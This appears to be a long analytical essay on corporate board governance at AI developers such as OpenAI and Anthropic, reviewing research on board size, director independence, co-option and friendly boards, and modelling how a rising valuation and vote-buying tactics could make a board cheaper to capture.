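The best-known test is Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996), which studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Its main measure was Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Investors tend to give a high Q to companies they think use their assets well. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Q, even after Yermack allowed for company size, industry, growth opportunities and insider share ownership. They also had better financial ratios.

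According to Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Yermack also found that a chief executive's chance of leaving depends more on the company's results when the board is small. A later study by YiLin Wu found the same. Of all the evidence on board size, this bears most directly on removal, but companies often present a dismissal as a retirement, so the data mix people whom the board pushed out with people who wanted to go.

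Almost all the boards in Yermack's sample had between six and 24 members, so his data provide little evidence about smaller boards, and he found no consistent pattern among them. Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998), in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms*, pointed out that most of the fall in firm value in his data came between five and ten members, with almost none between ten and 18. If that is right, the difference between six and ten members matters more than the difference between ten and 16.

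Eisenberg and his colleagues then studied much smaller boards at 879 Finnish companies from 1992 to 1994. The median company had a board of three and assets of about $800,000. Profitability relative to the industry median fell as board size rose from two to six. Jensen's account of chief executives dominating their boards doesn't fit these companies well, because the managers of a small private firm are usually its owners. Eisenberg's team suggested that communication problems may begin at much smaller board sizes than previously thought. They also considered another explanation, that the extra director at a growing Finnish company was often a banker who disliked risk.

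### Why the correlation can mislead

Hermalin and Weisbach warn in their survey that a company's results shape its board as well as the other way round. A company in trouble may add directors to help, which would make large boards look bad even if they were doing good. Something else could also drive both board size and results. Hermalin and Weisbach lean towards independence as the real cause, with size as a side effect. On this view, directors who want to stand up to the chief executive choose to keep their board small, and cutting a captured board from 12 members to six would leave it just as captured. Research on independence raises separate questions, mostly about who chose the directors.

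In the two economists' own theory, the chief executive bargains with the board. A chief executive with excellent results is hard to replace, and can use that position to get friendlier directors. If friendlier boards were also larger, successful companies would tend to have larger boards, the reverse of what Yermack found. So this kind of bargaining can't explain his result, although it might have hidden part of the effect.

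Eisenberg and his colleagues checked for reverse causation in 423 of their companies. After poor returns, more directors left and more joined, but boards did not grow overall. Yermack also concluded that board size affects performance more than performance affects board size. Such tests can rule out only the causes researchers thought to measure. It is also unclear why so many companies kept large boards if they destroy value.

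A German law allows something closer to an experiment. German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Since 1976, a company with more than 2,000 employees in Germany has needed at least 12 supervisory directors, and one with more than 10,000 has needed at least 16. A company with 9,900 employees is much like one with 10,100, so if performance drops suddenly above 10,000 employees, the larger board is the likely reason.

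Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023), in *Does Board Size Matter?*, compared companies on either side of the line from 1987 to 2016. Their main sample had 67 companies with between 7,500 and 12,500 German employees. Just above the line, return on assets was two to three percentage points lower, and Tobin's Q was about 0.2 lower, against an average of 1.35. They repeated the test at eight employee numbers where the law changed nothing, such as 8,000 and 12,000, and found no significant drop. They also compared 38 companies above the line with 38 below it around the time the law was introduced. Return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points more at those above the line.

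The estimates are rough because the sample is small and many companies just below the line had chosen large boards anyway, but they all point to harm from larger boards. A company might also avoid a bigger board by holding down its German workforce, although the researchers found no sign of this. The harm doesn't seem to be a temporary effect of adding new people, since it was larger when the researchers left out companies that had recently crossed the line.

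The German study, however, doesn't support the claim that larger boards protect chief executives. Of its four estimates of how often chief executives left companies above the line, two showed slightly more departures and two slightly fewer, and none was statistically significant. Departures were also no less sensitive to poor profits. Larger boards went with lower profit margins and with acquisitions that investors liked less, so the extra directors may have weakened the board's control of costs and its judgement of deals. The data on chief executives covered only some of the companies, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Still, this is the best-designed study, and it finds that oversized boards cost money but not that they make chief executives safer. The evidence that larger boards protect chief executives comes mainly from correlations like Yermack's.

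### Companies that gain from larger boards

Some companies seem to do better with more directors. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?*, found a U-shaped relationship between board size and Tobin's Q. They explained this by showing that Q rose with board size at complex companies, which need a lot of advice, and fell with it at simple ones. The number of outside directors accounted for the pattern. At companies that spend heavily on research, Q also rose with the proportion of insiders on the board. Jensen had wanted the chief executive to be the only insider, because nobody who reports to the chief executive can safely criticise them. For a research company, the insiders' knowledge may be worth some loss of independence.

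*Board Size and Firm Complexity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a more recent study of which kinds of complexity call for a large board. Tim Loughran, Bill McDonald and Jun Yang of the University of Notre Dame counted 53 words that signal complexity, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", in more than 75,000 annual reports of American companies from 1995 to 2022. Larger boards went with a lower Q on average, as in Yermack's study, but with a higher Q where the complexity lay in accounting, in hedging against financial risks or in the way the company was organized. Companies with complicated financing or a lot of litigation tended to have smaller boards, and for those with complicated financing a large board went with a lower Q. The researchers suggest that a small group handles such matters better because they are confidential and specialized. These results are still correlations, and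 counting words in a company's own reports is an indirect way to measure complexity.

Big companies don't necessarily have big boards. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, traced the board of JPMorgan Chase and its predecessors from 24 members in 1975 to 11 or 12 by 2002. The bank's revenue grew about 55-fold between 1976 and 2017. By then, they wrote, the conventional view was that a small board monitors best. Marissa Mayer's range of 8 to 15 directors for a company of OpenAI's importance therefore fairly described large companies, but their boards had reached that size partly by shrinking.

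### How far this applies to AI companies

No study looked at a company much like OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies Yermack studied come closest in scale, but they were mature industrial businesses whose shareholders elected the directors. The Finnish companies had boards similar in size to those of OpenAI and Anthropic but were thousands of times smaller. The German research compared boards of 12 and 16, half of whose members represented employees, so it provides little evidence on whether a board of six should become a board of nine.

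AI developers probably most resemble the research-heavy, complex companies in the study by Coles and his colleagues. An AI developer needs advice about security, law, public policy and the science itself, which favors a larger board with some insiders. But it also raises money in complicated ways and faces many lawsuits, and the Notre Dame study associates both with smaller boards. This evidence doesn't support a precise number of directors.

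A bigger problem is that these studies measure success by profits, market value or investors' reactions to deals. If a board delayed a profitable model because it might be dangerous, its company would score worse on all of these measures, at least at first. Small boards may well supervise better on behalf of shareholders, but that doesn't show they would do so for the public. Some of the reasoning still applies, because time runs short and people fear being on the losing side whatever the board is trying to protect.

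Jensen also thought that modelling boards on political democracy, with seats for different constituencies, would make them even weaker, which would count against putting representatives of workers, governments or the public on AI boards. His main evidence was the inefficiency of elected governments and of public bodies such as the Post Office, which is thin support for such a broad claim. The German companies don't settle the matter either, because they had the same proportion of employee representatives on both sides of the line.

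These articles also do not justify every small board. Lipton and Lorsch favored small boards, but they wanted at least two independent directors for each director with a connection to the company, and thought a good board needed five or six independent members. OpenAI's board in November 2023 had three employees among its six members, so by their standards it had too many insiders and too few independent directors.

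A six-member board has a reason to add at least one director, because six directors and seven both need four votes to dismiss a chief executive. If each director independently has a 60% chance of voting for a justified dismissal, a seventh member raises the chance of a majority from 54% to 71%. If each has a 40% chance, it rises from 18% to 29%. Adding two more directors makes little difference, changing the chance to 73% in the first case and 27% in the second.

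## Independent directors and who chooses them

Adding a seventh director to a board of six makes a justified dismissal more likely only if the new director is willing to vote against the chief executive, and nobody can observe that in advance. Stock exchanges and courts therefore look at directors' jobs, income and relationships. Research suggests that who chose each director also matters.

### How exchanges and courts test independence

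Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) both require most directors of a listed company to be independent, except at controlled companies such as Meta, where one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Each board decides which of its members qualify. On Nasdaq it must conclude that a director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement, and on the NYSE that the director has no material relationship with the company. Whatever the board concludes, both exchanges rule out some people, including anyone who worked for the company in the past three years, or who received more than $120,000 from it in any 12 months of that period, not counting fees for serving on the board. A large shareholding doesn't rule anyone out by itself, so a partner at a big investment firm that owns shares in the company can count as independent.

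Fixed rules like these are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they are better at detecting a director's ties to the company than ties to its chief executive. They also bind only listed companies, so a private company can call a director independent by any standard it chooses.

Delaware's courts ask the narrower question of whether a particular director could judge a particular matter impartially, given who has a stake in it. This usually comes up when shareholders sue an executive on the company's behalf and the court has to decide whether the directors can fairly consider the claim. Judges presume that directors are independent unless the shareholders produce facts that suggest otherwise. A director can be independent for one decision, such as buying an office building, but not for another, such as whether to fire the director's brother-in-law.

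In 2025 Delaware amended its statute to give the exchanges' tests more weight. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's test, courts now apply a stronger presumption in that director's favour when they review a deal in which somebody else at the company has a personal interest. The statute also provides that a director isn't suspect merely because the interested person nominated them.

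### A friend, a customer, a competitor and a believer

Neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq automatically bars a chief executive's friend from counting as an independent director, so the other directors decide, and they may be friends of the chief executive too. In 2004 Delaware's Supreme Court held that moving in the same social circles as Martha Stewart, and going to the same weddings, did not make her company's directors unfit to judge a claim against her. In 2015 it ruled the other way on a director who had been close friends with a company's chairman for 50 years, partly because the director's main job was at another business where the chairman had a lot of influence. A year later it doubted the independence of a director who co-owned a plane with the founder of the games company Zynga.

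A director who is chief executive of one of the AI company's customers has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with management. Suppose the customer has revenue of $2 billion and pays $50 million a year to an AI company with revenue of $20 billion. For a director to count as independent, the NYSE limits such payments to 2% of the customer's revenue (or $1 million, if that is more). The limit here is $40 million, so the director fails the test. Nasdaq sets its limit at 5% of the AI company's revenue (or $200,000, if that is more), which is $1 billion, so the director passes. Nasdaq's limit also rises as the AI company grows, even if the customer's products depend more on the AI company's models every year.

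A competitor's founder is unlikely to be too lenient with management, and could pass both exchanges' independence tests, because none of the automatic bars covers competition. But this director might gain from the company's troubles, including a badly timed dismissal of its chief executive, and the other directors would hesitate to discuss confidential plans with a competitor in the room. American antitrust law generally stops one person from being a director of two large competing companies at once, but it doesn't stop someone who has left a rival's board and kept their shares in the rival from becoming a director.

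Independence is hardest to judge when directors share the chief executive's beliefs, and this matters most at companies with a public mission. A director who joined because of the mission may have no financial ties and may be the first to vote against a chief executive who neglects it. However, a director who thinks only this chief executive can carry out the mission will be about as loyal as one on the payroll. Both directors would give the same answers on an independence questionnaire, so it would be more useful to know whether they have ever opposed the chief executive on anything important, and what would make them vote for dismissal.

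### Outside directors and the people who pick them

Early research gave some support to judging a board's independence by counting its outside directors. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2020) summarizes Weisbach's *Outside directors and CEO turnover* (1988) as finding that a chief executive's chance of losing the job depends more on the company's results when outside directors dominate the board than when insiders do. Ewens and Malenko also describe two studies of directors who died suddenly. The change in share price after an unexpected death gives a rough idea of what investors thought the director was worth, whereas a resignation might itself be a sign of trouble. Both studies found that directors contributed more value when they were more independent of the chief executive.

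The evidence that independent boards produce better companies is much weaker. One possible reason is that chief executives helped choose many of the directors who count as independent.

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied 766 appointments of outside directors at Fortune 500 companies in the mid-1990s. Companies appointed fewer independent directors, and more "gray" outsiders with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, or when no such committee existed. Share prices at these companies also reacted less favourably to the appointment of an independent director. Investors seem to have doubted a new director's independence when the chief executive was involved in the choice.

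The stock exchanges tightened their rules after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and took most chief executives out of the formal nominating process, though chief executives still suggest candidates. Since 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023), in *Searching For Directors*, checked the filings for 20,746 such directors and found that companies had named the source for only about a quarter of them. Among those, search firms recommended 44%, existing independent directors 30%, the chief executive 15% and other executives 5%.

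The directors whom chief executives and other executives recommended were not obviously better qualified than the rest. Shareholders later cast more votes against them than against those whom independent directors had suggested, which the researchers took as a sign that the executives' picks sided more with management. These directors had not drawn unusual opposition on other boards before, so the way they got the seat may have affected their behaviour. After three years they were more likely than the search firms' candidates to still be on the board and to chair it or one of its committees.

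Using a search firm doesn't fully solve the problem. About 26% of the search firms' candidates had a direct connection to a board member, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive. All these figures come from the minority of companies that followed the disclosure rule, and Ferri and colleagues found signs that companies were less willing to disclose a recommendation when it came from the chief executive.

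### Co-opted boards

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured a board's dependence on the chief executive by the share of its directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They called these directors co-opted, and called their share of the board its co-option. If three of eight directors are co-opted, co-option is 3/8, or 0.375. A second version weights directors by their years on the board, since newcomers may have less influence. If the three co-opted directors have served two years each and the other five have served six years each, the weighted figure is 6/36, or about 0.17.

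"Co-opted Boards" (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) covers S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% were co-opted, meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. The two measures were almost unrelated. Only about a third of directors were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive arrived.

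Coles and his colleagues then tested whether co-option changed the link between poor share returns and dismissal. When co-option rose by one standard deviation from its average, from 47% of the board to 79%, the link weakened by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared. The proportion of independent directors made no significant difference to the link. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive were associated with a weaker link, much like other co-opted directors, while those who were there before were associated with a stronger one. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay, and their pay wasn't tied more closely to results.

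Chief executives who stay longer accumulate more co-opted directors, and they may stay longer because they are good at the job. The researchers removed the part of co-option that tenure could explain and still found the effect. They also used the 2002 stock exchange rules as a natural experiment, because companies without a majority of independent directors had to appoint new ones. Any director who joins under a sitting chief executive counts as co-opted, so a reform intended to make boards more independent increased co-option, which predicts weaker supervision. The results mostly held up in this test.

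The study counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, which will include some who went willingly. It found a weaker link between bad results and dismissal when co-option is higher, but it doesn't show that co-opted boards dismiss fewer chief executives overall. Its regressions associate higher co-option with more forced departures at a given level of performance. This may be partly because they include only companies that had a forced departure, and co-option tends to climb until the chief executive leaves.

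Co-option also works badly as a measure at companies still run by their founders. Almost every director joined after the founder did, so co-option is close to 100% whether the founder chose the directors or fought to keep them out. Directors elected by Anthropic's trust still count as co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office. At OpenAI, the figure depends on whether one counts from Altman's original appointment or from his return. When someone other than the chief executive controls the seats, it is better to ask who picked each director and who could refuse to renew them.

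### How control passes from founders to investors

Founders of most venture-backed start-ups soon lose the power to pick directors. Ewens and Malenko combined regulatory filings with a commercial database to reconstruct the boards of 7,780 American start-ups from 2002 to 2017. The table gives the average number of directors of each kind after successive financing rounds.

| Financing round | Board size | Executives | Investors | Independent directors |
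|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 5.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The boards grow mainly because investors join them. After the first round, founders and other executives control 48% of boards and investors control 20%. By the fourth, investors control more than 60%. Founders' shrinking ownership explains only part of this shift, which remains after ownership is taken into account.

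Start-ups usually pass through a stage at which neither the founders nor the investors have a majority on the board. After its second round, the median start-up has two executives, two investors and one independent director, who casts the deciding vote when the two sides disagree, for example when the investors want to replace the founder and the founder's colleague is loyal. According to a summary of the research by Malenko, the founders and investors choose this director jointly. Anyone trying to influence the outcome would need to win over only one person, but both sides have a strong reason to watch that person closely.

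Ewens and Malenko call this role mediation. Founders fear that investors will remove them, and investors fear that founders will refuse to sell the company or step aside. A director less biased than either side can choose a compromise, which makes both more willing to commit at the start. The data fit this account fairly well. When a start-up's first investors included a firm with a record of replacing chief executives, the chance of having an independent director with the deciding vote was about a fifth higher. The chance was lower when the investors had backed the same founder before. About 1% of the independent directors had earlier professional ties to the founders. Ties to the investors were more common, rising from 20% of independent directors in the first round to 30% in the fourth.

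Founders keep control for longer when money is easy to raise. After the second funding round, investors controlled 60% of the boards of start-ups first financed in 2003, but only about 25% of the boards of those first financed in 2013. The supply of private capital grew over that period. Cheap cloud computing allowed a sharper test, because from 2006 some kinds of start-up no longer had to buy their own servers. Investors controlled an average of 29% of boards after the first major round, and this share fell by seven percentage points in the industries that benefited most, relative to other industries.

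An AI developer needs far more capital than a typical start-up, which on this evidence should give investors more control. But investors competing to get into a company have little bargaining power, so its founder can refuse to give up board seats. Malenko cites the extreme case of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, which raised billions of dollars while its founder and chief executive was its only director.

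Some AI companies have another reason to depart from the usual pattern. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust exist partly to stop investors from replacing leaders who put the mission ahead of profit, and investors would gain that power if they took over the board in the fourth funding round. The drawback is that nobody on the board has both a large financial stake and the votes to act on it. Venture capitalists are often tiresome directors, but they watch a chief executive closely because their own money is at risk. Where a nonprofit or trust holds the power, independent directors have to monitor the chief executive themselves, usually part-time, and there may be no opposing group to tell them when the founders' account is incomplete. How well the nonprofit or trust chooses directors therefore matters much more than how many of them are called independent.

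### The case for insiders and friendly boards

Outside directors get most of their information from management. At a research company, insiders may be the only directors who can tell whether a technical claim is true. This may be why research-heavy companies did better with more insiders on their boards in the 2008 study by Coles and his colleagues. Insiders who could easily find another job also have less to fear from disagreeing with the chief executive, and experienced AI researchers usually can.

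Shareholders may also do better with outside directors who are somewhat friendly to the chief executive, according to *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005). A board both advises the chief executive and supervises them. In the paper's mathematical model, the chief executive learns something about the company's possible projects and decides whether to tell the board. Sharing this information brings better advice, but it also helps the board to see when the chief executive's favourite project is the wrong one and to impose another. Chief executives dislike this, partly because it weakens their authority. Joseph Bower, a Harvard Business School professor quoted in the paper, thought that formally overruling a chief executive was "tantamount to firing" them. Above a certain level of board independence, the chief executive in the model stops sharing this information, so the board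 can't give such good advice.

A friendlier board could stop more bad projects than a strict one if the chief executive tells it about more of them. Suppose a strict board stops 90% of the bad projects it hears about, but the chief executive tells it about only a third of them. It stops 30% of all bad projects. A friendlier board that hears about 80% of them and stops 60% of those stops 48% overall. But if the friendlier board stopped only 30% of the bad projects it heard about, it would stop 24% overall, fewer than the strict board.

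On this theory, some signs of capture could be innocent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a related model in which shareholders encourage openness by choosing a friendly board and giving the chief executive a lot of equity, often together. High pay at a company with a friendly board might then reflect a sensible bargain, though other researchers would suspect the chief executive of helping himself. The model predicts friendly boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage, as at an AI laboratory. However, it doesn't easily explain the results of Coles and his colleagues, who found that chief executives with co-opted boards were paid more but did not have stronger incentives.

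*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) extends the friendly-board argument to chief executives who use AI. In the model, asking the board for help makes a chief executive look less able and raises the risk of dismissal. An AI adviser is private and almost free, so the chief executive asks the board less often. Shareholders respond by making the board friendlier still, and dismissals become rarer. The chief executive's pay also falls, which cancels the gain from a safer job. Giving directors AI tools reverses this only if the tools help directors considerably more than they help the chief executive. The paper does not test the model with data, but heads of AI companies are well placed to get such advice.

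### When the friendly-board argument fails

The benefit of a friendly board depends on who chooses the directors. Adams and Ferreira assume that shareholders do, but admit in a footnote that shareholders may have little effective control in practice. Shareholders would choose a board just friendly enough to keep the chief executive sharing information with it. A chief executive who picks the directors has no reason to limit their friendliness to that level.

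The argument for friendly boards is also about information that a chief executive might want advice on, such as which project to pursue. A chief executive who has hidden a failed safety test doesn't want advice about it. Telling a friendly board may be safer than telling a strict one, but saying nothing is safer still, so a friendly board is little more likely to learn the facts that would justify a dismissal. OpenAI's directors said in 2023 that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but a more sympathetic board would not necessarily have heard more.

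Both models, like the studies of board size, measure gains to shareholders. If a risky release would mostly harm people outside the company, a board friendly enough to suit shareholders may be much too friendly for everyone else. I think this is the strongest reason not to apply the argument directly to AI companies, even where shareholders or a mission body really choose the directors.

Adams and Ferreira also suggest avoiding the dilemma by separating advice from supervision. In their model, a chief executive has no reason to keep things from advisers who can't interfere, so making the supervisors more independent does no harm. Some European countries do this with two boards. An American company could partly separate the roles by assigning supervision to a committee of independent directors who don't give advice. The chief executive would still have little reason to confide in that committee,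 so it would need its own sources of information, including the right to question staff without the chief executive present.

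## Why a rising valuation makes a board easier to capture

A committee of independent directors with its own sources of information can still adopt management's views. Pay, shares, business ties, prestige and the wish to keep a seat can all have this effect without anyone breaking the law. Some of these influences get stronger as the company's value rises, while the number of directors hardly changes.

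### Lawful reasons to go along

Anthropic will pay each non-employee director $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in shares each year from the 2027 annual meeting, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express article on the company's prospectus. A director who hopes to serve another five years would lose about $2.1 million by not being reappointed. That sum matters much more to a retired academic than to the head of a large company.

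A director's own investments can matter more than the director's fees. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026. Financial Express reported in a companion article that a company he and his wife own bought just under $10 million of Anthropic's shares before the listing. That holding was worth about $16.5 million at the first day's closing price of $97.17, reported in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The paper gain is about 14 times his yearly pay as a director and committee chair.

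The purchase was legal, Anthropic disclosed it, and most shareholders like directors to have their own money in the company. Nothing suggests that it has affected a vote. But any director with a large shareholding would probably lose money, at least at first, by voting to hold back a profitable model.

Other interests are harder to classify. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, set up a donor-advised fund that expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, according to Financial Express. Money in such a fund can only go to charity, so Hastings couldn't keep any gain, though he might care a lot about how much the fund can give away. Another director, Yasmin Razavi, has no shares in her own name but is a general partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm whose funds own some. Her colleagues all know about that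 interest and can allow for it, so it is less worrying than an interest nobody has noticed.

Business ties can be indirect too. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic, suppliers of its computing power, sellers of its models and direct competitors. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through their cloud marketplaces, and the company warns in its prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest. A director who runs a software company that depends on Google's cloud but buys nothing from Anthropic would pass both stock exchanges' tests for business ties, but would still have a reason not to offend Google when the board discusses a contract with it.

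Prestige can influence a director even when no money is involved. A seat on the board of one of the world's most valuable companies brings introductions, invitations and offers of other seats, and the higher the valuation, the more a director has to lose by upsetting whoever controls reappointment. In the St Gallen and Zurich research, directors who forced out a chief executive tended to lose board seats afterwards.

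Directors also learn most of what they know about the company from the people they supervise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use its AI to build better AI. The claim may be true, but a director who hears it at every meeting may come to believe it because of the repetition, and will then approve faster development with a clear conscience.

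This makes drift very hard to tell from honest agreement. A director may vote for a risky release because the safety evidence convinced her or because she was thinking about her shares, and she may not know which it was. A pattern over many decisions would be better evidence, for example if directors with shares voted differently from directors without, or if a director's opinions changed soon after she invested. Outsiders can rarely look for such patterns, because companies seldom publish how each director voted.

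### What a majority costs

Suppose that somebody, perhaps a supplier, an investor or the chief executive, would gain a share g of the company's value V from a compliant board. They need k directors to go along. Doing so would cost each of those directors L, which covers lost reputation, legal risk, a bad conscience and anything else they would mind. The interested party has to make up for that cost, so capture pays when:

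gV > kL

Anthropic's value has risen fast enough to illustrate the effect of V. Anthropic (2025) announced valuations of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) put the figure at $350 billion in November, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) put it at $380 billion in February. Anthropic (2026) raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May. On 19 November 2026, its first day of trading, the company closed at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

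The Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic had five directors once Hastings joined in May 2025, so three made a majority. A majority takes four votes on a board of seven and eight on a board of 15. The table sets g at 0.1% and divides the gain by the number of votes. It illustrates the model and isn't a finding about any director.

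| Date | Valuation | Gain per needed vote, 3 of 5 | Gain per needed vote, 4 of 7 | Gain per needed vote, 8 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $20.5 million | $15.4 million | $7.7 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $61 million | $46 million | $23 million |
| November 2025 | $350 billion | $117 million | $88 million | $44 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $127 million | $95 million | $48 million |
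| May 2026 | $965 billion | $322 million | $241 million | $121 million |
| November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $583 million | $438 million | $219 million |

If the board grew from five to seven members over this period, the gain per vote needed would rise from about $20 million to about $440 million. The last valuation includes shares that staff have yet to receive, as funding-round valuations usually do. The National valued the company at about $1.27 trillion counting only shares already issued, which would make the gain about $320 million for each of the four votes needed.

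A tenth of a percent is a reasonable figure for g. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, found in a draft prospectus that Anthropic planned to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services. A 1.6% price rise on a contract that size would bring Google about $1.75 billion.

The number of votes needed depends on what the interested party wants. Approving a contract takes a majority, but if two insiders on the board are loyal to the chief executive, keeping the chief executive in office takes only one other director on a board of five and two on a board of seven. The gain per vote needed to keep the chief executive would rise from $61.5 million to $875 million.

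A board can't add seats fast enough to offset the rise in valuation. It rose about 28-fold between March 2025 and November 2026. To hold the gain per vote at its starting level, a majority would have had to grow from three directors to 86, which means a board of about 170. Lipton and Lorsch worried about communication problems on boards of more than ten, and on a board of 170 those problems would be overwhelming.

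In principle, L could keep up with V, because scrutiny also grows with a company's value. If L were a fixed proportion of V, V would cancel out of the inequality and growth would make no difference, though L would still have to be high enough to begin with. A rule that raises L also affects every director, whereas a new seat adds one more person who may be just as easy to persuade.

The model is exaggerated in one respect, because nobody can lawfully give a director $440 million. The favours that pass without comment, such as a consulting contract or a donation to the director's university, are worth far less, and the limit on them doesn't rise 28-fold when the company's valuation does. So a large gain per vote mostly shows how much effort somebody might put into getting round a director's objections.

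Shares are different because the money comes from the stock market. If a director owns a fraction s of a company worth V, and a decision would raise its value by a fraction h, her net loss from going along is only L − shV, where L is her loss before counting the shares. For example, a director might hold shares worth $5 million when the company is worth $61.5 billion. A risky release would raise the share price by 10%, but approving it would bring her reputational damage and sleepless nights equivalent to losing $2 million. Her shares would gain only $500,000, so she would vote against it. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, the same stake would be worth about $142 million (ignoring dilution from new shares) and would gain $14 million. She breaks even at a valuation of about $246 billion, which Anthropic passed in the autumn of 2025. Above that, she gains by approving the release even if nobody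 offers her anything.

The same stake is poor protection against people who overcharge the company. If a supplier overcharged it by $1.75 billion, the company would lose 0.1% of its value, and a director with $142 million in shares would lose $142,000, which she may well not notice.

A ban on shareholdings, like the one on OpenAI's old nonprofit board, removes the part of the formula that grows with V. It also removes one reason for directors to do their job carefully, since directors with shares lose money if the company keeps a bad chief executive.

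### Why a larger board may cost no more to win

So far the interested party has had to compensate each of the k directors in full, but buying votes can cost much less. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that an outsider can control a committee's decisions at no cost if the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

An earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2004), explains the trick with three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, and needs two of their three votes. All three would lose heavily from the sale. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. If a neighbour expects the other two to vote the same way, their own vote can't change the result, so they may as well take the penny. If they expect the other two to split,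 voting yes gets them full compensation and a penny more. So all three vote yes, nobody's vote is decisive, and the developer pays three pennies in total for their votes.

This works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity each yes vote is decisive, so the developer would have to compensate everybody. If a chief executive or supplier could do the same with a board, winning over 86 directors would cost no more than winning over three. That weakens the case for adding seats much more than my arithmetic about Anthropic did.

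The trick works only if the buyer can see how each member votes and the members trust the buyer to pay. If the buyer can offer only a flat payment for a yes vote, or a payment to chosen members if the proposal passes, the cost rises back to L for each member of a bare majority. This is the kL of the simple model, so extra seats then raise the price.

A sensible chief executive would not make the developer's offer to a director, but could lawfully get much the same effect by telling each director, perhaps truthfully, that the others have already agreed. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) give this example in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*. If each director expects a decision to pass however they vote, the chief executive can win their support with small favours.

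In the model, the buyer can't pay extra for decisive votes and knows only that each member's loss if the proposal passes is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. On a committee of three, a buyer who pays only two members must give each of them 1 to be certain of winning, a total of 2. Paying all three costs only 8/27 each, or 8/9 in total, because each member is less likely to be decisive when the other two are also paid, and so expects less harm from voting yes. If each of the other two votes yes with probability v, a member's chance of being decisive is 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is v therefore expects to lose 2v²(1 − v), which is never more than 8/27.

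The same formula gives the cost for larger boards, in multiples of the largest loss that a director could suffer.

| Directors | Paying a bare majority in full | Paying every director a little |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.18 |
| 15 | 8 | 1.62 |

Tripling the board from five members to 15 raises the lower price by a little over half. In both papers the buyer often ends up with far more votes than needed, so a unanimous board isn't evidence that nobody has captured it.

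The price of capturing a board also depends on why its directors object. Dal Bó splits the simple model's L into two parts. D is the harm a member suffers if the bad decision passes, and P is the harm of having voted for it, such as guilt or blame, whatever the result. A buyer who can reward decisive votes differently pays the smaller of k(D + P) and nP, where n is the size of the board. Suppose that on a board of seven D is $10 million and P is $1 million. The two amounts are then $44 million and $7 million, so the buyer pays $7 million. Doubling D would not change that price, doubling P would raise it to $14 million, and adding two directors would raise it only to $9 million.

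On this account, a board is much harder to capture if its directors would hate to be the person who voted yes. Caring deeply about what happens to the company or the public doesn't help much, because each director can tell herself that her vote won't change it.

Secret ballots can protect a committee too, because a buyer who can't see individual votes has to reward the outcome. In the example that would cost kD, or $40 million, even though a secret ballot also removes any public blame. Publishing votes protects the committee better only if P is above about $5.7 million. Company boards usually neither vote in secret nor publish their votes. The chief executive, who is the person most likely to reward directors for their votes, is often in the room and can see how each one votes, while most of the people who might blame them can't.

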